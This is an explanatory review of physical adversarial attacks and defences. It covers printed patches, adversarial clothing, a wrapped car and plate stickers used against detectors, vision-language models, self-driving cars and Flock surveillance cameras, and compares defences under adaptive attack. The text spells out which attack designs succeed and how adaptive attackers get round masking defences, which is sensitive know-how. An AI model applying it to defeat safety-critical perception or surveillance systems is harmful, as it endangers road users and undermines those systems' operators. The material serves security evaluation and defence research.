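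Adding unlabelled pictures to adversarial training improves the balance between accuracy and robustness, according to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026). The kind of data also matters. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies hard examples, whose useful signal is smaller than the largest change the attacker can make. It proves for a simple model that training on more of them raises normal accuracy on hard test examples but lowers accuracy under attack. The model learns to use a signal that the attacker can reverse, such as the faint texture that separates cats from dogs.

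### Have newer and larger models lost the weakness?

*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. They tested three conventional detectors, three open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever object the user names, and five small vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text. They used EOT and full access to each model's internals to make a separate patch for each model, then pasted it digitally onto people's bodies. To exclude the effect of covering the body, they counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square. The table gives the share of these pictures in which the patch stopped the model from boxing the person correctly.

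| Model | Type | Parameters | Everyday photographs | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Conventional | 9.5 million | 78.3% | 86.1% |
| YOLO26s | Conventional | 9.5 million | 65.3% | 38.7% |
| RT-DETRv2 | Conventional | 20 million | 61.9% | 80.4% |
| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary | 76 million | 18.2% | 25.3% |
| GDINO-Tiny | Open-vocabulary | 172 million | 63.6% | 62.1% |
| GDINO-Base | Open-vocabulary | 233 million | 54.9% | 40.2% |
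| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language | 1.3 billion | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language | 2.1 billion | 57.7% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language | 2.1 billion | 20.1% | 39.7% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Vision-language | 3.0 billion | 55.2% | 15.4% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | Vision-language | 3.1 billion | 14.3% | 5.8% |

Model size explains little of the difference. InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL are the same size, yet on everyday photographs the attack worked almost three times as often on InternVL3. How a model writes its answer seems to matter more. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 begin an answer with a token that signals a box, so an attack can remove the box by making that one token less likely. The other three models write the coordinates as ordinary text, so they nearly always give a box, though sometimes in the wrong place. Liang, Luo and Yuan consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing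 one, because the rest of the system gets no warning. But a misplaced box would still set off an intruder alarm.

The low figures may also understate how vulnerable the text-writing models are. The attack tried to suppress the box, and one designed to move it might work better. Rewording the request, with the same patch, raised MiniCPM-V's figure from 9.2% to 42.7%.

Newer models seem to resist older adversarial patterns. In some of the test pictures, people wore adversarial T-shirts made for earlier detectors, and every model detected at least 95% of them. But new patches pasted onto the same pictures defeated YOLO11s and YOLO26s every time. Patches made for other models also do limited harm. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches designed for image classifiers lowered the mean average precision of YOLO versions 8 to 11 by only 3 to 4 points. An attacker therefore needs a pattern suited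 to the current model, but can still make one with access to the model's internals.

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) tested RF-DETR, a recent detector, against a patch that hides people. The detector's average precision was 72.7% under attack and 89.2% with the paper's defence added, so the patch probably lowered the undefended detector's score by at least 16 points.

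### Does it help to let a model reason for longer?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and for many attacks written in text, longer reasoning drives the success rate towards zero. Longer reasoning helped less against altered pictures in a test by Zaremba and colleagues, described in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025). They gave a version of OpenAI's o1 faintly altered pictures made to fool Google's Bard models. The attack succeeded on 46% of them, and on 39% at the longest reasoning time shown. The test did not include patches, and OpenAI has since replaced o1 with much stronger models, so these results are weak evidence of how today's largest models would cope with a printed pattern.

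McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked picture. They compared three similar vision-language models that had no, moderate or extensive adversarial training. Their white-box attack altered the whole picture to make the model produce an insult, and they measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the insult. Adding an instruction to ignore any text in the picture raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the model with extensive adversarial training. The instruction made almost no difference for the model with moderate adversarial training, and the attack still succeeded on the model with none.

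They found the same pattern in InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. Longer reasoning added little robustness until they adversarially trained the part of the model that processes pictures. In one example, an altered picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning, while the original model wrote that there was no snout and gave the wrong answer.

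## How well do these attacks work against systems in use?

Most of the success rates so far count single frames or photographs. A camera in use films each person for many frames, and every frame is another chance to detect them. The adversarial T-shirt by Xu and colleagues hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of frames. Suppose the wearer crosses the camera's view in ten frames, and a single detection sets off an alarm. If the frames were independent of each other, the probability that the shirt works in all ten would be

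$$0.57^{10} \approx 0.004,$$

so the wearer would get past 0.4% of the time. Now imagine a shirt that hides 57 of every 100 wearers in every frame, perhaps because they walk straight towards the camera, and never hides the other 43. Its success rate per frame is the same, but 57% of its wearers get past. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same pose, distance and light, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and the true figure probably lies somewhere between 0.4% and 57%.

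The wearer's chance of escape also depends on how many detections trigger the alarm. If it requires three in a row, to avoid false alarms, the wearer gets past in 63% of passes even when the frames are independent. The same 57% figure is therefore consistent with either almost certain detection or better than even odds of escape. Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don’t fool security cameras* warned, based on this figure, that wearers have a high chance of being detected.

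*Ethical Testing in the Real World*, a 2020 review of how researchers test physical attacks, found claims that went beyond what the tests supported. For example, Thys and colleagues suggested from their trial of printed patches that security systems with similar detectors might be vulnerable. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) quotes the reviewers' complaint that clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height and weight, or how people wore the clothes. If a pattern works on some bodies and not on others, an average over a few volunteers does little to predict whether it will work for someone else. The review also warns that people who rely on an untested attack to avoid detection may put themselves in danger.

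### From missed frames to missed stops

Driving gives a clearer measure of success, which is whether the car stops. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a self-driving car run the sign. They printed full-size signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. For each stretch of road, mostly 5 metres long, they recorded how often a detector found the sign.

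They then put these rates into a driving simulator. Whenever the simulated car should have detected the sign, the program dropped the detection with the probability measured at that distance. The rest of the car's software tracked the sign, planned the route and controlled the brakes as usual. They ran each attack ten times at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 miles per hour).

The five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, averaged over all distances, but the car never ran the sign.

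The main reason is that the attacks worked at the wrong distances. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop, so it has to detect the sign from farther away than that. One attack on YOLOv3 hid the sign in 53% of frames overall, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90% of them. Trackers also keep track of an object when the detector briefly misses it. The tracker in Baidu Apollo, an open driving system, drops an object only after six missed frames in a row. If the detector misses the sign in 10% of frames, independently, the chance that it misses the sign in any given six consecutive frames is about one in a million.

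The average can also include failures that the attack did not cause. The 71% comes from an attack on YOLOv2, which could not detect even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. The miss rate for the unaltered sign, averaged in the same way, is 66%, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

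Wang and colleagues then changed which views the attack optimises for. Earlier attacks used EOT with all sizes of the sign equally likely. But if a sign of width $L$ is at distance $D$ from a camera with focal length $f$, its size in the picture is

$$s = \frac{fL}{D},$$

and for a car moving at constant speed, the number of frames at each size is proportional to $1/s^2$. The camera therefore records about four times as many frames with the sign 30 pixels wide as with the sign 60 pixels wide. The new attack samples sizes in these proportions. It also ignores distances at which the detector could not find the sign anyway, or at which the car could no longer stop in time.

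| Detector | Frames missed, original attack | Frames missed, new attack | Runs in which the car ran the sign, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71% | 88% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 53% | 70% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5 | 41% | 62% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The table leaves out speeds at which the car also ran the unaltered sign, and the 10% required an extra smoothness penalty. The success rate per frame poorly predicted whether the car would run the sign. The original attack on YOLOv2 hid the sign in 71% of frames and had no effect on the car, while the new attack on YOLOv5 hid it in 62% of frames and made the car run it every time at 35 miles per hour.

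However, two things weaken the finding that the original attacks were harmless. When the researchers varied the car's settings, they found that at 35 miles per hour with gentle braking, the original YOLOv5 attack made the car run the sign in 20% of trials with one tracker and 50% with another. With harder braking, the car stopped every time. The simulator also treated the frames within each stretch as independent, which probably made long gaps in detection, the kind that cause a tracker to drop a sign, rarer than they would be on a real road.

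An attack on pedestrian detection caused collisions in simulation without any redesign. Wang and colleagues digitally pasted Xu and colleagues' T-shirt pattern onto a person in real video and repeated the simulation with three detectors. The car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, from 7% at 25 miles per hour to 80% at 35. Against YOLOv2, the pattern hid the person in 86% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, where the car has to decide whether to brake. Redesigning the pattern raised the average collision rate to 82%.

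These were all white-box attacks in a simulator, against a car that relied on its camera to detect the sign or the person. The researchers suggest that a car could check its camera's output using lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

### Traffic signs and cars on sale

Carmakers don't publish the software that recognises traffic signs in their vehicles, so an outsider has to design an attack against another detector and rely on it transferring to the vehicle. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested such attacks on four unnamed vehicle models from the best-selling brands in the United States. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the country in 2023. Earlier researchers had tested at most one vehicle model each.

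The researchers used stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, with stickers meant to stop the car from recognising them. The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute detector and vehicle. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor copies of the attacks do not explain the gap, because the researchers had first tested their versions on the detectors used in those papers. Their success rates were 60.5% against the original 63.5%, 84.5% against 60.5%, and 98.7% against 98.8%.

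The 6.67% is an average over 30 combinations, two in which the attack worked every time and 28 in which it never did, so it is not the chance that any given car will miss an altered sign. For the owner of a car with the affected function, the attack works every time. The published results also did little to predict which combinations would succeed, since one of the successful attacks had a transfer rate below 20% in its original paper.

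Wang and colleagues think that the cars' memory for signs accounts for much of the resistance. An ordinary tracker forgets an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it. The commercial systems they examined commonly remember a sign's type and position until the car has passed it, however long that takes. To hide a sign, an attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To make the car recognise a sign that isn't there, an attack has to succeed only once. If $p_i$ is the chance of success at moment $i$, and the moments are independent, then

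$$P(\text{hide}) = \prod_{i} p_i \qquad\qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1 - \prod_{i} (1 - p_i).$$

If an attack has a 57% chance of success at each of ten moments, it hides a sign only 0.4% of the time, because it must succeed at every moment. An attack that fakes a sign needs to succeed only once, so at the same odds it works 99.98% of the time. Using their own model of sign memory, Wang and colleagues found that the gap between these success rates can exceed 93 percentage points. When they recalculated the results of published attacks, some reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector.

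Fake signs may therefore be the greater danger for these cars. A car that acts on signs by itself could brake suddenly at a false stop sign, while a false speed limit may only mislead the driver if the car just displays it. But the road tests covered only hidden signs, so the estimate for fake ones comes from calculation.

A surveillance system that saves a record at its first detection is like a car that remembers signs, because both keep what they detect in a single frame. An attacker can add a false record by fooling the system once, but has to fool it in every frame to stay hidden.

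### Clothes and cameras with unknown software

In 2026, the artist Simon Weckert made a shirt covered in blurry green and pink shapes, in response to AI cameras the police had installed near Kottbusser Tor, an underground station in Berlin. *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes a test of the shirt in front of a camera running YOLO. The "person" box disappeared whenever the reporter held up the shirt and came back when the shirt came down.

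This is good evidence that the shirt can fool that detector, but the test was easier than walking past in the shirt, because Koebler held it up in front of the body, which keeps it fairly flat and facing the camera. Nobody held up an ordinary shirt for comparison, so part of the effect may come from covering the body, as it did with the cardboard patch.

Weckert doesn't claim that the shirt works on the police cameras, because the police won't say what software they use. YOLO was a reasonable guess, since many cameras run some version of it. Weckert plans to release a new pattern with each new version of YOLO. This fits Liang, Luo and Yuan's finding that T-shirts made for older detectors hardly ever fooled current ones. A software update could therefore make a shirt useless without its owner knowing.

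Some clothes on sale can prevent at least one commercial camera from detecting the wearer. For Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, the reviewer walked past an off-the-shelf AI camera, first in ordinary clothes and then in garments from several brands. The camera did not detect the reviewer in any of the garments tested from Yelo Pomelo or AntiAI Clothing. Reflectacles glasses did not prevent the camera's "human detected" alert, but they did stop an iPhone from recognising the reviewer's face. The test rightly counted whole walks past the camera instead of frames, but it was informal and involved only one person and one model of camera.

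In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested, in real-life conditions, disguises made by designers and compared the results with earlier computing research. They concluded that attacks on digital pictures work well but do not capture the complexity of live face recognition.

### Thirty-one million tests and one Toyota

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City, runs a project called noRecognition that makes patterns for clothes and cars. A program generates a pattern, tests it against detection software, adjusts it and tries again. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (August 2026) reported that the project had run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that could defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms tested.

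These were digital tests, and the patterns beat the algorithms one at a time. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen said that beating a single model was "a solved problem for me", but that the search for one pattern that works across many models was still going on. Someone passing a camera with unknown software would need such a pattern. The number of tests also shows how much searching was done, not how well the patterns work. A search that tries millions of patterns on the same 11 programs will find some that suit those programs, but further searching adds little evidence about other programs.

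As of June 2026, the project still aimed to test printed fabric against physical cameras, according to Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026). By August, the project was raising money for a limited run of T-shirts, sweatshirts and neck gaiters, each with its own pattern. Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns off the project's website so that camera operators can't train their software on them. This protection weakens once people wear the clothes in public, because the cameras still record the pattern.

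The first public test took place in August at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock Safety camera. Flock's cameras read number plates and also identify vehicles by features such as make, colour, damage and roof racks. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, as quoted by TechSpot. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) reported that the camera recorded the car but did not classify it as one. It also noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

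Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras*, published in September, reports less favourable results from the video. Without a wrap, the camera detected the car as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. It still detected the car with the pattern on the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team also covered the windows.

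| Car | Result in the September account |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected, with over 90% confidence |
| Bodywork wrapped | Still detected |
| Bodywork and windows wrapped | Camera did not trigger |

The last result shows that a commercial camera can miss a whole car, but not that the pattern was responsible. Covering the windows added more of the pattern, which may have helped, since coverage made a large difference in simulated clothing tests by the makers of AdvTiles. But it also hid the windows, which help make a car look like a car. Testing a plain wrap over the bodywork and windows would have separated the two explanations, but Carscoops mentions no such test. It also doesn't give the number of passes, so we can't calculate a success rate to compare with those in the research papers.

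Carscoops adds that Flock's cameras respond to details such as the wheels and the car's heat, which the wrap left largely unchanged. Leaving the tyres uncovered had also weakened the camouflage that Liang, Liang and colleagues simulated.

Neither Carscoops article includes a response from Flock about the test. Even if the wrap worked every time, it would be of little use on the road, because it blocks the driver's view through the side windows and, as Carscoops remarked, makes the car easy for anyone to pick out. The wrap affects only the automatic search, so a person watching the recording would spot the car at once.

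### Number plates

Flock says more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its products, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). The Blaze reports that Flock has over 100,000 cameras. At that scale, even a low rate of missed or misread plates affects many vehicles.

A plate reader usually has to find the plate in the picture, read its characters and compare them with a list of wanted vehicles. An attack can target either of the first two steps. The Blaze describes work by the researcher Max Harari, who optimises a grey pattern for the frame around a plate to keep the software from finding the plate while leaving it readable to people. Carscoops reports that the journalist Benn Jordan demonstrated a clear sticker that confuses the software that reads the plate but leaves it readable to people. Neither outlet gives a success rate,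 so these demonstrations don't show how often either attack would work on a passing car.

How much a misread character matters depends on the comparison with the list. Suppose a reader gets each of seven characters right 95% of the time, independently. It then reads the whole plate correctly in

$$0.95^7 \approx 70\%$$

of pictures. If an attack lowers the rate for one character to 20%, the whole plate comes out right in only 15% of pictures. But the other six characters are still all correct in 74% of them, so a search that allows one wrong character would usually find the car anyway.

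Police do use partial matches. In *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, the security expert Schneier quotes an account that says officers using lists of wanted vehicles want an alert if the camera reads any of the characters they entered. Officers are then supposed to check the picture against the plate they are looking for. Looser matching makes it harder to avoid detection by altering one character, but it also produces more false alerts about drivers with similar plates, and the result depends on how carefully the officer checks.

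A system that also records a car's make, colour and damage can still be used to search for the car when it fails to read the plate. To avoid such a search, the driver would also have to prevent the system from detecting the car, which the wrapped Toyota did only with its windows covered.

Independent tests of these cameras would be more informative than further demonstrations, but they are hard to get. IPVM, a company that tests security equipment, has published rankings of plate readers from seven manufacturers other than Flock. It reported that it had repeatedly offered Flock full price over two years, and that Flock had blocked every purchase.

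## Which defences hold when the attacker knows about them?

Adversarial training has held up best against attackers who know the defence, though detectors trained this way still lose much of their accuracy when people wear clothing printed with adversarial patterns. Certified defences offer a guarantee, but only against small patches. Programs that find and mask a patch can work well against patterns designed without the defence in mind, but most fail once the attacker adapts. There is less evidence on defences that compare several sensors or several moments in time.

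### Why a defence must face an adaptive attack

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the picture reaches the detector. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an ordinary gradient-based attack makes no progress. But the detector is hardly any safer, because an attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient and then check the result on the full system. Researchers call this false protection "obfuscated gradients".

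*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how often defences that seemed robust have failed. Seven of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, and adaptive attacks got around all seven. A later study found that all thirteen defences it examined, published between 2018 and 2020, could be broken.

Standard attack software can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that AutoAttack, a widely used package, succeeded at most 52% of the time against one defence for image classifiers, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 85% of the time. The paper also warns that adaptive tests can have bugs. One bug let the perturbation grow at every stage, so after five stages it could be five times the permitted size.

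DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a programme on such attacks called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA's *GARD* page states that defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and that tests often used simplistic measures with little relevance to security. Much of what the programme released was therefore for testing. These releases include Armory, a platform for testing defences in set scenarios, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches. Google contributed "test dummies" for researchers to study, each representing a common idea for a defence.

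As GARD wound down, a senior DARPA official said it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), which gives no success rates. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, one of GARD's evaluations added patches to driving scenes digitally, so it did not test printed ones. GARD's clearest public conclusion is about how to test defences, and it doesn't recommend a particular one. DARPA's later programme *SABER*, which attacks military AI systems in field exercises, is based on the view that the operational security risks of these systems "remain largely unknown".

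### Finding the patch and masking it

Masking defences search the picture for anything that looks like a patch, paint over it and pass the result to the detector. LGS looks for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, and Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict. SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained on examples of patches. NutNet uses a generative model to pick out areas unlike those in clean pictures.

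*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine patch defences on 11 detectors, using 94 patches pasted into photographs. Without a defence, average precision for detecting people was 30.7%. NutNet raised it to 76.5%, PAD to 76.1% and NAPGuard to 75.9%, while the weakest defence, DIFFender, reached 56.2%. PAD needed about 30 seconds per picture, which is too slow for live video. NAPGuard located the patches most precisely, but NutNet protected the detector better, so more precise location did not always mean better protection.

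They also photographed 30 kinds of printed patch at different distances, angles and light levels, 540 frames in all. Defences that had worked well in digital tests generally worked well on these photographs too, except PAD, which sometimes misidentified people as patches and masked them.

These patches were made to fool the detectors, without regard to the defences. *PAD* (2024) reports that its method cut attack success on the APRICOT photographs to 2.27%, its most impressive figure. The patches in those photographs are older than PAD, so they were not made to evade it either.

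When Zheng and colleagues let the attacker adapt to the defence, SAC and LGS were easy to bypass. Against LGS, the attacker only had to make the patch smoother, which the total variation penalty used for printing already does. PAD and DIFFender held up better because PAD relies on a large segmentation model that makes gradient-based optimisation difficult, and DIFFender relies on a process with built-in randomness. It is therefore unclear whether these two defences are strong or the attack was too weak.

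Jedi's resistance is better explained, because an attacker who lowers a patch's entropy to evade Jedi also makes the patch less effective. This holds only for attacks confined to a patch, and Jedi does much worse against adversarial clothing.

How well a trained defence works also depends on its training examples. SAC initially reached an average precision of 4% on a pattern from Wu and colleagues' invisibility cloak. After Zheng and colleagues retrained it on their larger collection of patterns, which did not include that one, it reached 71%. This is a large gain against an existing pattern, but the attacker had no chance to adapt to the retrained version.

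### One outfit against nine defences

A larger pattern can help an attacker defeat a defence. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, first showed this with a defence called FNC, which caps unusually strong responses inside the detector. Against patches of the usual size, FNC kept average precision above 53%, compared with 37% for the undefended detector. When the researchers made the patch 1.5 times as wide and optimised it against FNC, FNC's advantage disappeared.

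They then designed a shirt and trousers on a 3D model of a person. They optimised one pattern against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once (undefended, with FNC, and with adversarial training), because clothes optimised against a single model tended to fail against at least one defence. They had the cloth printed and tailored, filmed two people turning in a circle 4 metres from the camera, and took evenly spaced frames. An attack on a frame counted as successful if no "person" box both had more than 50% confidence and overlapped the person by more than half.

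| Defence | What it does | Clothes made against the undefended detector | Clothes made against all three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on faint changes to whole pictures | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | Masks areas of high entropy and sharp change | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF | Adds a specially trained frame around the picture | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | Suppresses sharp changes between pixels | 28.1% | 82.8% |
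| Jedi | Finds areas of high entropy and fills them in | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE | Finds and clips unusual internal responses | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| SAC | Finds patches with a trained network | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | Finds patches with a trained network | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | Caps strong internal responses | 95.3% | 98.4% |

The percentages are the share of frames in which the attack succeeded. The adversarial training row shows most clearly why adaptive tests matter. The defence stops the first set of clothes in nearly every frame, but the second set gets past it in almost two frames out of three. Clothes made against the adversarially trained model alone succeeded in 76.6% of frames.

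Seven of the nine defences failed even though the attacker had not optimised against them. SAC and NAPGuard gave exactly the same figures as no defence, which suggests that they found little to mask on the clothes. Both were trained to detect patches, which look different from a whole outfit.

The test was small. Two people of similar build wore the clothes, and the percentages are all consistent with a total of 128 frames. The attack worked less well from the side, but from the front it succeeded in more than 80% of frames against every defence. These rates count single frames, not whole walks past a camera.

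### What PBCAT adds to training

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. Each training step computes a change to the current pictures that makes the detector do worse, then adjusts the detector's parameters to do better on the changed pictures. Knowing this doesn't help an attacker get around the defence, because there is no separate filter to bypass.

The adversarially trained detector in the clothes study had seen only faint changes, of up to 4 of 255 brightness steps per pixel. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, added patches to that training. With $\theta$ for the detector's parameters, $x$ for a picture, $y$ for the correct boxes and $L$ for the detector's loss, the method solves

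$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \Big[ \max_{\delta_p,\, \delta_g} \; L\big(f_\theta(x + M \odot \delta_p + \delta_g),\, y\big) \Big].$$

Here $\delta_g$ is the faint change to the whole picture, $\delta_p$ is a stronger one of up to 64 brightness steps, and the mask $M$ confines the stronger change to parts of the objects. The program builds the mask as follows:

1. It gives each object a 50% chance of receiving a patch, so that the detector also keeps learning from clean objects.
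2. It places a square at a random spot within the object's box. With a fixed position, the detector could learn to work out the box from the patch.
3. It divides the square into 64 smaller ones and computes how strongly the loss responds to each.
4. It keeps the half with the strongest response.

For a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, the square covers 20% of the box and the parts that remain cover 10%.

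Training on larger patches doesn't work. When Li and colleagues doubled the width of the square in a version with 16 parts, average precision against one clothing pattern fell from 51% to 25%. Large patches may destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from. The faint change covers the whole picture, as clothing covers most of a body, but leaves the object recognisable.

They tested the detectors on the cardboard patch by Thys and colleagues, the repeating texture by Hu and colleagues, and the 2023 camouflage clothes. In each case, the attacker had full access to the defended model. The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision in detecting people.

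| Defence | No attack | Patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Training on faint changes only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Training on patches alone gave less than 2% precision against either kind of clothing, so the combination matters. Choosing the parts of the patch by their effect on the loss also helped a great deal. Choosing them at random gave only 14% precision against the repeating texture.

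Accuracy without an attack fell by only 0.8 points on ordinary photographs, and rose from 86.4% to 92.5% on the computer-generated scenes used for the clothing tests. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training on faint changes only. This does not include the earlier adversarial training of the network's first layers on a large collection of photographs. Li and colleagues did not test YOLO, a family of detectors that many cameras use, because no such layers were available for it. Once trained, the detector needs no extra step for each picture.

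The gains were uneven on other detectors. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT reached 57% against the camouflage but only 17% against the repeating texture. PBCAT did very well against attackers without access to the defended model. A Faster R-CNN trained with PBCAT had an average precision of 91% and 86% against two kinds of patch made on an ordinary Faster R-CNN.

All these figures come from digital tests. Li and colleagues argue that this is enough, because attacks usually get weaker in print. But digital results may not predict how defences compare in print. In the clothes study, Jedi was the best of the nine defences against the final outfit in simulation and only fifth in print. Li and colleagues also ran PBCAT on four videos of people in adversarial clothes and report that it detected the people in most frames, but they give no counts. PBCAT was not among the nine defences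 in the clothes study, and nobody in that study designed an outfit to beat it.

*ARMOR* (2026) tests another training method against printed patches on car roofs filmed from above. The patches lowered an undefended detector's confidence from 0.83 to 0.01, while the ARMOR detector's confidence was still 0.75. But the patches came from an earlier attack and were not designed to defeat ARMOR. With motion blur, the defence also lowered confidence in cars without a patch, from 0.92 to 0.65.

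### Covering parts of the picture in turn

Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents one that works with any image classifier. Because a patch is confined to one place, the program can make copies of the picture, each with a different part covered, so that at least one copy has the whole patch hidden. It then covers parts of the copies a second time to find out which copy that is.

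In one example, a picture of a stop sign is divided into six columns and contains a patch at most two columns wide. Five masks, each two columns wide, are enough for one of them to cover the patch wherever it is. Here the patch is assumed to lie on columns 1 and 2, and the attacker is assumed to be able to choose the classifier's answer whenever any of the patch is visible.

| Columns covered | Patch still visible | Answer | After adding each mask in turn |
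|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | None | Stop | Always "stop": accept |
| 2–3 | Column 1 | Yield | Not checked |
| 3–4 | All | Yield | Not checked |
| 4–5 | All | Yield | Not checked |
| 5–6 | All | Speed limit | "Stop" once columns 1–2 are covered: reject |

The attacker controls four of the five copies, and a majority vote would return "yield". The program instead checks each copy whose answer disagrees with the majority by adding a second mask, trying each position in turn. The "stop" copy has no patch left, so its answer stays the same under every second mask, and the program returns "stop". The "speed limit" copy still contains the patch, so one of the second masks will cover it and change the answer. If no minority answer passes this check, the program returns the majority answer.

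For this to work, the classifier must be able to recognise the clean picture with any two masks on it:

$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for every pair of masks } m_0, m_1.$$

If it can, the attacker can't change the final answer. A wrong answer can't be unanimous in the first round, because the mask covers the patch in one copy. It can't pass the second round either, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer. If the correct answer is in the minority in the first round, it always passes the second. The proof holds for any pattern the attacker chooses, so knowing the defence doesn't help.

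On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, and its guarantee held for 62.1% of pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. Earlier certified defences classified only about 55% of clean pictures correctly. PatchCleanser can be slow, because with 36 masks it may have to run the classifier about 1,300 times on a single attacked picture.

The guarantee covers only patches within limits the defender sets in advance, though Xiang and colleagues can adapt the masks to other shapes or to two patches. If a person fills 20% of the picture and adversarial clothes cover 60% of the person, the pattern takes up 12% of the picture, six times the tested limit. Masks large enough to cover it would also cover most of the person, leaving the classifier little to recognise. The 62.1% also describes a set of test pictures with known labels, so an operator can't use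 it to tell whether the answer for a new picture is safe.

PatchCleanser labels a whole picture, but a surveillance camera needs a detector, which locates and labels each object. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences for detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. Against a single patch on YOLOv3, the defences raised average precision from 32% to 69%, compared with 87% for NutNet, which is not certified. A certified defence makes more sense than an uncertified one when the attacker knows the system and can only place a small patch. However, ObjectSeeker's computing time grows exponentially with the number of patches.

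### Checking against other sensors and earlier frames

A printed pattern changes how a person looks to an ordinary camera but not the person's shape or warmth. A system that also has lidar or a thermal camera can therefore raise an alarm if either sensor detects someone. If an attack makes the ordinary camera miss 60% of people and the thermal camera misses 10%, both miss the same person 6% of the time, assuming the misses are independent. The system also raises more false alarms, because a false detection by either sensor is enough to trigger one.

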